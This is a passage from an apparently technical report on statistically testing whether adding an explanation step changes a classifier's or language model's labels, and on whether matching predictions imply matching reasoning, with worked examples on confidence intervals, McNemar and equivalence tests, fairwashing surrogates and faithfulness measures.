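The difference arises because a language model writes its label as free text. C2S-Scale was instructed to copy a name from the list of options, but it often used names from the Cell Ontology, a standard vocabulary of cell types. For example, the pancreas atlas uses "alpha" where the ontology uses "pancreatic A cell". Fang and colleagues therefore counted an answer as correct if it corresponded to the same ontology term as the atlas's label.

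That rule affects the results for the lung atlas, the only one in which accuracy rose. Four basal cell subtypes in that atlas share one ontology term, so an answer that names the wrong subtype, or none, can still count as right. A stricter rule might have reduced or reversed the gain.

The table's columns also don't seem to follow a single rule. In the first immune atlas, 56 cells switched between right and wrong but only 39 changed type, which couldn't happen if the same rule decided both. Subtracting the 197 cells that switched between right and wrong in total from the roughly 365 that changed type is therefore an unsafe way to count changes from one wrong answer to another. The label text gives a firmer result, because an answer can't switch between right and wrong unless its text changes. The text changed for 610 cells, and for 413 of them the change didn't affect whether the answer was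 right.

For their main multiple-choice tests, Fang and colleagues used a different procedure that many developers could adopt. Their software first looks for an exact match with one of the options, then for a match ignoring capitals and punctuation, and then checks whether the answer contains exactly one option. Two further steps handle answers that contain several options or only part of one. An answer that matches nothing counts as wrong.

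Searching a model's answer for one of the options can produce the wrong label when the answer includes an explanation. For example, software that looks for department names would record "this isn't a delivery problem" as delivery. The company should separate the label from the explanation before matching, apply the same rules to both conditions, and write the rules before it sees the results.

The test also needs a rule for answers that contain no valid label. Atreja and colleagues excluded them when calculating accuracy. When they asked PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, to rate the sentiment of film reviews, 78% of its answers were usable without an explanation and 92% with one. Accuracy among the usable answers rose from 50% to 56%, but correct answers as a share of all reviews rose from roughly 39% to 51%, about twice as large an improvement. For a paired comparison, it's better to treat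 "no valid label" as a label of its own, so that both conditions cover the same inputs.

### What accuracy can show about changed labels

Fang and colleagues count changes for individual inputs, but the other experiments in this section report only accuracy or the share of each label. Sometimes those figures are enough to work out how many labels changed.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues asked their four models for increasingly elaborate explanations of image classifications, always before the label. They used the same images and examples throughout and a temperature of 0. Average accuracy was 93.8% with a label only, 93.6% with a plain-language explanation, 93.1% with a list of visual features, 92.3% with if-then rules and 90.1% with formal logic. More than half of the decline came at the last step, so the formality of the explanation seems to affect accuracy more than the request for an explanation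 does.

On photographs of flowers, all four models were 100% accurate when they gave only a label. Any changed label must therefore be wrong, so the error rate in each other condition equals the disagreement rate. Plain-language explanations and feature lists changed no labels, if-then rules changed 0.3%, and formal logic changed 3.5%. On pictures of textures, accuracy was 85.8% both with a label only and with a plain-language explanation, so the explanation could have changed anywhere from none to 28% of the labels.

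The effect also varied between models. LLaMA 4 Scout's accuracy on textures rose from 76.4% to 86.1% when it had to use formal logic, although the average over the four models fell.

### Explaining before or after the label

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, compared all three conditions. The explanations were quotations from the text that supported the label. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 texts from each of five datasets and reported these accuracies:

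| Task | GPT-4, label only | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, quotes first | Gemini, label only | Gemini, label first | Gemini, quotes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 89.3% | 89.7% | 86.1% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Scientific claims | 84.3% | 87.0% | 83.3% | 82.0% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Personal attacks | 77.7% | 79.0% | 74.3% | 70.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Effects of treatments | 80.9% | 87.0% | 88.8% | 76.7% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
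| Health claims | 73.3% | 83.5% | 78.3% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

GPT-4 did better with the label first on four of the five tasks. Elbakian and Carton found that order significantly affected GPT-4's performance on three of them (reading comprehension, scientific claims and health claims) and Gemini's on none. They nevertheless write in their introduction that order doesn't matter, which fits only the Gemini results.

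Asking for a label followed by quotations did better than asking for the label alone in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the quotations came too late to affect the label. The worked examples may explain this. In the conditions with explanations, the examples probably included evidence that people had picked out, which could have taught the model what to look for. If so, the comparison measures the effect of better examples as well as the effect of asking for quotations.

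Another problem with the quotes-first figures is that they leave out texts for which the model produced no valid quotation. For GPT-4 on the effects of treatments, this excluded 121 of the 300 texts, so the 88.8% accuracy is 159 right answers out of 179. Accuracy on all 300 could be anywhere from 53% to 93%, depending on the labels for the missing texts, so the apparent advantage over the other conditions may not exist.

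The models also sampled their answers, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and each text came with its own random selection of examples. Repeated label-only runs would have shown how much accuracy varied from this randomness alone.

### Moderation and safety classifiers

A changed label matters a lot when the label decides whether a comment stays online or a prompt reaches a chatbot. In Elbakian and Carton's small test on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, GPT-4 labeled 233 of 300 comments correctly when it gave only a label and 223 when it quoted evidence first. Those totals are consistent with anywhere from 10 to 144 changed labels.

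The share of each label can narrow such a range. Every changed label moves one input from one label to another, so if $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of label $k$ in the two conditions, the disagreement rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

In Atreja and colleagues' experiment, asking Falcon-7B, a small open model, for an explanation raised the share of comments it called toxic from 78.4% to 91.6%. This suggests that at least 13% of its labels changed, but the bound is rough because about one answer in eight was unusable. ChatGPT's accuracy on the same comments barely changed, from 71.3% to 71.2%. On film reviews, however, the share ChatGPT called neutral rose from 19.7% to 54.4% while every other label became rarer, so at least about a third of its labels must have changed. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be less sensitive.

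*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test. The researchers prompted Ministral 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to judge whether users' prompts were safe, giving either a verdict alone or a verdict followed by a reason. They used deterministic decoding. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts.

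| Test set | Measure | Verdict only | Verdict, then reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, mixed prompts | Balanced accuracy | 76.8% | 77.1% |
| WildJailbreak, synthetic prompts, many of them disguised | Balanced accuracy | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| ToxicChat, real users' prompts | Balanced accuracy | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts that look harmful | Flagged as unsafe | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| OR-Bench, harmful prompts | Flagged as unsafe | 94.7% | 93.1% |

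Asking for a reason lowered the score on WildJailbreak by 4.5 points. A company that tested only on Aegis would miss this loss and conclude that the request is harmless. On OR-Bench, the request made the model flag slightly fewer prompts, both harmless and harmful. At least about 90 of the 15,000 verdicts on harmless prompts and 10 of the 655 on harmful ones must have changed. Unusable answers counted as wrong, which may also explain some of the lower scores.

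Alderete and colleagues also trained much smaller models, with 400 million parameters, to write a reason after the verdict. Training on the reasons can change the verdicts because the model learns both with the same weights. When they trained only a small set of added weights, balanced accuracy on Aegis was 78.7% without reasons and 82.7% with them, and the models flagged 66% of harmless OR-Bench prompts without reasons and 29% with them. Part of the gain in accuracy may be due to a poorly chosen learning rate for the models without reasons.

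They then replaced the reasons with one fixed sentence of about the same length. Accuracy was 78.2%, no better than with only a verdict, so the longer answer alone didn't produce the gain. Reasons taken from other prompts produced about half the gain.

The company could also use a fixed sentence as a control for prompts, by asking its model to write the label and then a stock phrase such as "Thank you for your message". If this changes as many labels as asking for an explanation does, the changes probably come from the longer answer format rather than the request to explain.

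## Sample size, intervals and tests of "no change"

When the company inserted its explanation layer, 50 of 1,000 messages got a new label. Another 1,000 messages from the same period might have given 43 changes, or 60. To judge the layer, the company needs to know how far its 5% could be from the rate over all the messages it receives or, if a test finds no changes, how high that rate could still be.

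### An interval for the disagreement rate

A method for 95% confidence intervals should produce a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method, the Wald interval, uses a normal approximation. If $x$ of $n$ labels changed, the observed rate is $\hat d = x/n$ and the interval is

$$\hat d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n}}$$

For 50 changes in 1,000 messages, the 95% normal-approximation interval is 3.6% to 6.4%, which is reasonable. The method is unreliable near zero because it estimates the spread from the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain few changes also gets a narrow interval. With one change in 1,000, the interval starts below zero. With no changes, it has no width, which wrongly implies that the rate is exactly 0%.

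The problem also occurs in less extreme cases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, warned that the usual textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe can't be trusted. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 questions that 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

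The Wilson interval goes through the possible true rates instead. For each one, it works out how much samples would vary if that rate were true, and keeps the rate if the observed one lies within $z = 1.96$ standard deviations of it. Solving for the two ends gives

$$\frac{\hat d + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit $u$ is the rate at which a sample would contain $x$ or fewer changes only 2.5% of the time:

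$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} u^k (1-u)^{n-k} = 0.025$$

The lower limit is the change rate that would produce $x$ or more changes in 2.5% of samples, or zero if $x$ is zero.

| Labels changed | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 3.8% to 6.5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.06% to 0.94% | 0.21% to 1.17% | 0.16% to 1.16% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
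| 0 in 2,400 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.16% | 0% to 0.15% |

Five changes in 1,000 are therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%, more than twice the observed 0.5%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends in its subtitle that the margin of error be defined relative to the size of the proportion. A margin of half a percentage point hardly matters for a rate of 20% but matters a lot for a rate of 0.5%.

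Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, considers both reasonable. To support a claim that changes are rare, I would use Clopper–Pearson, since its coverage never falls below 95%.

### When no label changes

When none of $n$ decisions change, the Clopper–Pearson equation for the upper limit $u$ simplifies to $(1-u)^n = 0.025$. Blagojevich and Sunderland use this to get an upper limit of 0.15% for the restarts that changed none of their 2,400 decisions. At that rate, a product that makes a million decisions a month would have about 1,500 of them changed.

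If only the upper limit matters, the whole 5% risk of error can go on that side, and the limit $u$ is found by solving $(1-u)^n = 0.05$. The solution is approximately $3/n$. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation, called the rule of three, for medical trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. For 2,400 inputs it gives 0.125%, compared with 0.15% for the two-sided limit, so a report should state whether its limit is one-sided.

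The same equation gives the size of test that a claim requires:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-u)}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of changed predictions is below 1%, a developer needs to test 299 inputs and find no changes. For a rate below 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995. Allowing one change raises the number of inputs for the 1% claim to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628.

The developer has to choose how many label changes to allow before starting. Adding more messages after each change until the limit looks good enough would give the layer several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level would no longer hold. It's also wise to allow a few changes, because a layer that changes 0.5% of labels meets the 1% requirement but has a 78% chance of changing at least one label in 299 and failing a test that allows none.

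### What McNemar's test asks

McNemar's test uses the inputs on which exactly one of two classifiers is right. If $b$ inputs went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The McNemar test's null hypothesis is that the two success rates are equal (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*). If they are, a change is equally likely in either direction.

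Of the 1,000 decisions that changed in Clef's 4-bit version, 436 went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, we'd expect 433 of these 866 to go from right to wrong, give or take about 15, so 436 is unremarkable. The $z$ value is 0.20, and the p-value, the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the models were equally accurate, is 0.84. This test assesses whether accuracy changed, not how many decisions did. It ignores every decision that stayed the same, so the p-value would be the same if the test set had contained only the 1,000 that changed.

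People use McNemar's test to decide whether two sets of labels agree, which *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) calls a misuse. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found an extreme example among 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. On one set of 198 exam questions, compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. Accuracy was identical and the p-value was 1, although a third of the answers had changed.

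The version of the test matters when there are few changes. Fagerland and colleagues tried five versions in 9,595 scenarios where the true success rates were equal. The exact test's false alarm rate, which should be at most 5%, was below 4% in every scenario, so the test also misses real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, whose false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, or half that probability if the split is even.

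Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, defend testing accuracy rather than counting changed answers. When they reran Llama 3.1 8B without modifying it, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Differences that should have been harmless, such as different hardware, raised this to as much as 2.8%. They conclude that there is no principled null hypothesis for the number of changed answers. A null hypothesis of zero would be useless, because it would be rejected because of ordinary variation. But a company can measure its own noise floor, or decide how many changed answers it will accept, and test against that number.

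### Testing for sameness

A non-significant difference may only mean that the sample was too small. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026) compared two networks that classify images of the digestive tract. Out of 400 test images, one network alone was right on 11 and the other alone was right on 5. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the gap in accuracy could plausibly have been from 0 to 3.25 percentage points. Because they had decided that a gap of 3 points would matter, the result showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

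Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites Greene and colleagues' review of 88 medical reports that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after a test for a difference was non-significant. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and in no case had the researchers stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

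An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as some tolerance $\delta$, and the researcher needs evidence against that. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. For accuracy, it amounts to checking whether this 90% interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$:

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

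The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% risk of error. With 22 right-to-wrong and 20 wrong-to-right changes in 1,000 messages, the company's interval for the change in accuracy is −1.3 to +0.9 percentage points. The two classifiers are equivalent in accuracy if the tolerance is 2 points, but the test can't show equivalence within 1 point.

A non-inferiority test is one-sided. The modified classifier passes if the lower end of the interval is above $-\delta$, however much better than the original it might be. The test suits an operator who would welcome an improvement, but not an auditor who wants to know whether the modified classifier makes the same decisions as the original.

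Neither test puts an upper limit on how many labels changed. When Asare and colleagues used cross-validation to test their networks on all 4,000 images, the networks differed in accuracy by 0.43 percentage points, with a 90% interval of −0.33 to 1.18, so their accuracies were equivalent within 3 points. But one network was right and the other wrong on 178 images, and the reverse was true on 161, so they gave different labels to at least 339 images, or 8.5%.

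For a claim about labels, the tolerance has to apply to the disagreement rate itself. A rate can't be negative, so only the upper limit matters, and the claim is supported if the one-sided 95% upper limit is below the tolerance. For 50 changes in 1,000, that limit is 6.3%, so the company could claim a rate below 7% but not below 6%, even though it observed 5%.

### Choosing the tolerance

The choice of tolerance can decide whether two conditions count as equivalent. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, three of 15 pairs of conditions were equivalent with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and all 15 were with a tolerance of 10. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a tolerance of 10 points. McNemar's test showed a statistically significant difference between the languages for four models, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, which is within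 the tolerance.

*Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a guide to drug trials, defines the tolerance as the largest clinically acceptable difference and recommends that researchers specify and justify it beforehand. For a classifier, the tolerance can be justified by the cost of a changed decision. Suppose the message company receives 50,000 messages a month and values the explanations at €6,000 a month. It is willing to lose €3,000 of that to changed labels and €3,000 to lower accuracy. Each changed label costs about €1, because staff have to look for related messages in two departments, so the company can accept 3,000 changes a month, or 6% of messages. Each additional message in the wrong department costs another €6, so it can accept 500 of these, or a loss of 1 percentage point of accuracy.

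A missed tumour does far more harm than a false alarm, so a hospital might set a strict limit on changes from "tumour" to "no tumour" and a looser one on changes in the other direction.

Some researchers report the smallest tolerance their data would support instead of choosing one, which lets readers apply their own standards. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this, as do Asare and colleagues (1.18 points for the cross-validation). If the company has to decide whether to launch, it still needs a limit set in advance, because any result can be made to look acceptable when the limit is chosen afterwards.

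### Planning the size of the test

To show that disagreement is below a tolerance $t$ when the developer expects a rate of $d$, the approximate number of inputs for an 80% chance of success is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{t(1-t)} + 0.842\sqrt{d(1-d)}}{t-d}\right)^2$$

With a tolerance of 6% and an expected rate of 5%, the company needs about 3,300 messages. If it expected a rate of 3%, it would need only about 320. Running both classifiers on a few thousand messages usually takes little work, since this test needs no correct labels.

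For accuracy, Singh gives a formula that depends on $p_d$, the share of inputs on which exactly one model is right:

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\, p_d}{\delta^2}$$

The required sample size depends on how often answers switch between right and wrong, not directly on how difficult the questions are. For a tolerance of 2 points, Singh calculates 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA, a harder set of science questions, because compression typically switched 14% of MMLU answers but only about 5% of GPQA answers. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions needed.

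The formula assumes that the two models are equally accurate, and it is more optimistic than Singh suggests. The sample size it gives has an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, but only about a 60% chance of passing an equivalence test, because the estimate must also be far enough from the other limit. Raising that chance to 80% takes 39% more inputs, or about 3,000 for MMLU. The company only needs non-inferiority within 1 point, and 4.2% of its messages switched between right and wrong, so it needs about 2,600 messages.

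### Related inputs

All these calculations assume independent inputs. Suppose a developer writes 200 prompts and ten paraphrases of each, for 2,000 inputs. If the layer changes the label for one paraphrase, it will probably change it for others. Anglin describes the standard correction, which divides the number of inputs by the design effect

$$1 + \rho(B-1)$$

where $B$ is the number of inputs in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. With $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$ the design effect is 5.5, so the 2,000 inputs are worth about 364 independent ones. If none of the labels changed, the one-sided upper limit rises from 0.15% to 0.8%.

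$\rho$ also can't be estimated from a test in which no predictions change. The cautious solution is to assume that the predictions for a prompt's ten paraphrases always change together and count only the 200 prompts, which raises the limit to 1.5%. The same reasoning applies to running one message through a language model ten times or comparing five retrained heads on the same 1,000 messages, because neither adds new messages.

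### Comparing the layer with a control

The company also wants to know whether the layer changes more labels than a control does. Because both comparisons use the same messages, it can use a paired bootstrap. A computer draws a new set of the same size at random from the test messages, with repeats allowed. It keeps all the labels for each message together, calculates both disagreement rates and records the difference. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

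Blagojevich and Sunderland used 2,000 repetitions. The 8-bit version of Clef-flash for vLLM differed from the uncompressed model on 51 decisions and from itself after a restart on 5. The difference between these two rates was 1.92 percentage points, with an interval of 1.33 to 2.50, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which records were chosen.

Like the Wald interval, the bootstrap works poorly when the proportion of changed labels is near zero. If no label changed, no resample contains a change, and the interval has zero width. Blagojevich and Sunderland switch to the Clopper–Pearson interval in that case. For small samples, Anglin suggests adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling.

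When inputs are related, the computer should draw whole groups, such as a prompt with all its paraphrases. Even then, the intervals can be too narrow. Anglin ran simulations with about 30 texts per person, drawing all of a person's texts together. With fewer than 20 people, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. A Wilson interval adjusted for both the design effect and the number of people did much better.

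### Many labels and many layers

Suppose a developer tests 20 labels separately for damage, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and the layer has harmed none of the labels, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each label a threshold of 0.25%. Holm's method, which *NOLLI* applied to its 12 models, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 12, the next with 5% divided by 11, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

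Whether a claim of sameness needs this correction depends on how the claim is worded. If the developer will claim that all 20 labels are below the tolerance, and only when every label passes, ordinary 95% limits are enough. That claim is false only if at least one label is over the tolerance, and such a label has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the developer instead wants to publish a list of whichever labels passed, each of the 20 is a separate chance to be wrong, so the correction is necessary. When no predictions change, the correction only roughly doubles the number of inputs needed to show a rate below 1%, from 299 to 597 per label.

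Choosing the layer with the lowest change rate on the test set also makes the reported rate too low. Suppose ten candidate layers each change 5% of labels in the long run. On 1,000 messages, their observed rates will have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and if they vary independently, the lowest of the ten will be about 3.9% on average. A developer who picks that layer and reports 3.9% understates its long-run rate because of chance variation. Choosing the layer on one set of messages and measuring its rate on another avoids this bias.

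Singh's experiment suggests that such a choice can be fragile. It compared two 4-bit compression methods that each use a small sample of text to set their parameters. Drawing a different sample changed which method scored better in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

### Datasets of unequal size

A single average over several datasets depends on how they are weighted. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six layers from Laya, its decisions changed on 0.9% of 1,221 inputs like its training data and on 9.1% of 800 exam and common-sense questions. Pooling the inputs gives 4.1%, and averaging the two rates gives 5.0%. A user with only one of these kinds of input would see neither rate. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, weighting all 12 tasks equally instead of by size raised the compressed models' disagreement rates by 26% to 36%.

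The company should report each dataset separately. If it also needs a single figure, it should weight the datasets to match the mix of inputs it expects to receive, and set those weights before the test.

Removing easy inputs distorts the rate as well. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to switch between right and wrong, because McNemar's test uses only the answers that do switch. This nearly halved a benchmark of 12,032 questions and kept 1,662 of the 1,864 switches that one form of compression caused. But the share of answers that switched rose from 15.5% to 24.4%, so the shorter test works well for detecting a loss of accuracy but doesn't reliably estimate how often users will notice a change.

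### From counts to a sentence

The company used its first 1,000 messages to help choose the layer, so it collects 4,000 new ones from November, with only one message per customer. This is more than either of the sample sizes it calculated, 3,300 and 2,600. It has already written down its limits of 6% for changed labels and 1 percentage point for lost accuracy.

The original and modified classifiers disagree on 196 messages, or 4.9%. The Wilson interval is 4.3% to 5.6%, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.5%, below the limit of 6%.

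The company then pays people to label those 196 messages. They find that 87 predictions changed from right to wrong, 80 from wrong to right and 29 from one wrong department to another. Accuracy fell by 7 messages in 4,000, or 0.2 percentage points. The standard error is $\sqrt{167 - 49/4000}/4000$, or 0.32 points, which gives a 90% interval of −0.7 to +0.4 points. The lower end is above −1, so the modified classifier passes the non-inferiority test.

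Finally, the company compares the layer with its controls, five heads retrained without the layer. The most disruptive control changed 71 labels, 40 of which also changed with the layer. Another 156 labels changed only with the layer, and 31 changed only with the control. The paired formula works here too, with 1.96 in place of 1.645 for a 95% interval. Disagreement was 3.1 percentage points higher with the layer (95% interval 2.5 to 3.8), so retraining the head is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

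The company can say, "We tested the layer on 4,000 customer messages from November that played no part in building or choosing it. Adding the layer and retraining the head changed 196 labels (4.9%, 95% interval 4.3% to 5.6%), which is within the 6% limit we set beforehand. Retraining the head alone changed at most 71. With 95% confidence, accuracy fell by no more than 0.7 percentage points." These results don't support a claim that the layer leaves predictions unchanged.

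## Whether matching predictions show matching reasons

The company has shown that its layer changes few labels. To conclude from these matching outputs that the explanation describes how the original classifier decides, the company would have to assume that models giving the same answers reason in the same way, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out.

### Rules that agree on every message

Take the earlier case of a classifier that responds to a currency sign and a tree that checks for the word "charged". They agree on all of the company's test messages if each one contains both or neither. Two further rules would agree with them as well, and all four give different results when someone edits a billing message:

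| The message goes to billing if it contains | As written | Without "charged" | Without the currency sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| the currency sign | billing | billing | other |
| the word "charged" | billing | other | billing |
| at least one of them | billing | billing | billing |
| both of them | billing | other | other |

Another ten thousand messages of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these rules. But if the company's web form starts removing currency signs, the classifier will stop sending messages to billing, while anyone relying on the tree will expect it to keep sending them. Even if the word or the sign appears without the other in 1% of messages, the first two rules still agree on the other 99%.

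Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead by leaving out features people would object to, and they showed when such explanations exist. Suppose the best explanation of a lender's classifier disagrees with it on 3% of applicants. The best classifier that can't use race disagrees with the original on 2%, because other features carry most of the same information. Banning race from explanations of this second classifier raises the best explanation's disagreement with it by one percentage point. Adding up the possible disagreements, as with the controls for restarts, gives an explanation that never mentions race and disagrees with the original classifier on at most 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 8% of applicants.

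In one experiment, researchers wrote rules for bail decisions that used race and gender, and an explanation of those rules that used neither but mentioned previous jail terms and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the actual rules.

### Surrogates that hide a bias

A developer can search for such explanations on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company that has to explain its decisions to a group of people who complain of unfair treatment. Their program, LaundryML, looks for short lists of if-then rules that match the original classifier but treat two groups more equally. It scores each list by

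$$(1-\beta)\,\text{mismatch} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the weight on fairness and brevity. Unfairness is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. From the candidates, the researchers kept those at most half as unfair as the original and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

On census data about income, the original classifier had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The chosen list had a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. An auditing tool that ranks features by influence placed gender second for the original classifier and last for the list. On records of criminal defendants, the gap fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%, so an auditor who required 90% would have rejected that explanation.

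A simple calculation shows why high fidelity offers so little protection. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from a majority and 40% from a minority that makes up a tenth of the total. A surrogate copies every decision, except that it approves a third of the minority applicants whom the lender rejected. It now approves 60% of both groups, so the bias has vanished from the explanation, but it disagrees with the lender on only 2% of applicants. In general, if $w$ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, and $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_I$ are the gaps in the original and the surrogate, the bias can be hidden at a cost of

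$$\text{disagreement} \ge w\,(\Delta_B - \Delta_I)$$

When the group is smaller, a deceptive explanation needs to disagree with the classifier on fewer predictions. For the income data, the minimum disagreement is at most 3.6%, so most of the rule list's 9.2% disagreement probably came from using so few rules.

More flexible surrogates did better. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, used logistic regression on four datasets and several definitions of fairness. Surrogates less than half as unfair as the original had fidelity above 92% on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on defendants and 90% on credit card defaults. The credit card result is weaker evidence because the original gaps there were 4 points or less. Requiring fairness lowered fidelity only slightly compared with a surrogate trained without that requirement. The surrogates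 also matched the original about as well for people outside the group that complained, and matched other classifiers trained for the same task. A fidelity threshold is therefore unlikely to catch them, even on new data.

In the lender's case, the mismatches themselves reveal that the surrogate is deceptive, because they are all in one group. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). It measures how often the surrogate gives a positive prediction when the original did, and how often it does so when the original gave a negative one, then compares these rates between groups. The lender's surrogate approves 33% of the minority applicants the original rejected, but none of the majority applicants it rejected. In the paper's experiments, the difference between groups was much larger for surrogates built to deceive than for those built honestly.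 A company that knew about the detector could evade it only by leaving a gap of more than 10 percentage points between groups in the surrogate, which would largely defeat the purpose of the deception.

They also proved that even an honest surrogate usually understates the bias. If it answers yes to a share $T$ of the original's approvals and a share $F$ of its rejections, in both groups alike, then

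$$\Delta_I = (T - F)\,\Delta_B$$

With $T$ at 95% and $F$ at 5%, a 20-point gap shrinks to 18 points, so a smaller gap in the surrogate doesn't prove dishonesty. Neither does a higher mismatch rate for some groups, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates often fit some groups worse than others.

An auditor who has the lender's decisions can calculate the 60% and 40% approval rates directly, without a surrogate. But those rates don't show which features produced the gap, so a misleading explanation can still mislead the auditor about the cause. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

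### Explanations made of random concepts

A measure of faithfulness should at least give a meaningless explanation a bad score. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, checked whether existing measures do. They studied methods that explain an image classifier through concepts, which are directions in its activations, and give each concept an importance for each label. To score such an explanation, a researcher has to choose a way to turn the concepts back into predictions, and the score depends heavily on that choice.

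They took a network that sorts photographs into about a hundred categories and prepared three explanations of its last layer. The first used the layer's own weights, so it was correct by construction. The second kept the correct concepts but gave them random importances. The third made both random. A sound measure should give the first a perfect score and the third the worst. Each cell shows how often the reconstructed prediction matched the network's label, followed by the total variation between their probabilities:

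| Measure | Correct explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| ICE-Eval | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%, 0 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

C-SHAP-Eval got the order backwards. It trains a small network with a million weights to rebuild the activations from the concepts, then passes them through the classifier's last layer. Random directions can preserve a lot of information about the activations, and a flexible enough network can recover it, so the 97.6% reflects that network more than the concepts. The 9% for the correct explanation looks like a training failure. Training the same measure with another objective gave about 6% in all three cases.

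ICE-Eval also rebuilds the activations, but without training anything. It detected the random concepts, but it does not use the concepts' importances, so it gave a perfect score to an explanation that ranked the concepts at random.

SURF, the measure Kumar and Ahuja propose, rebuilds nothing. It computes each label's score as a weighted sum:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}$$

Here $c_{i,k}$ is how strongly concept $k$ for label $i$ is present, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. If "mentions a payment" has a strength of 2 and an importance of 0.8, and "mentions a refund" has a strength of 1 and an importance of 0.3, the billing score is $2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.3 = 1.9$. They insist on such simple arithmetic because the reader of an explanation has to do something similar in their head, and the concepts don't explain the label if getting from one to the other takes a million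 extra weights.

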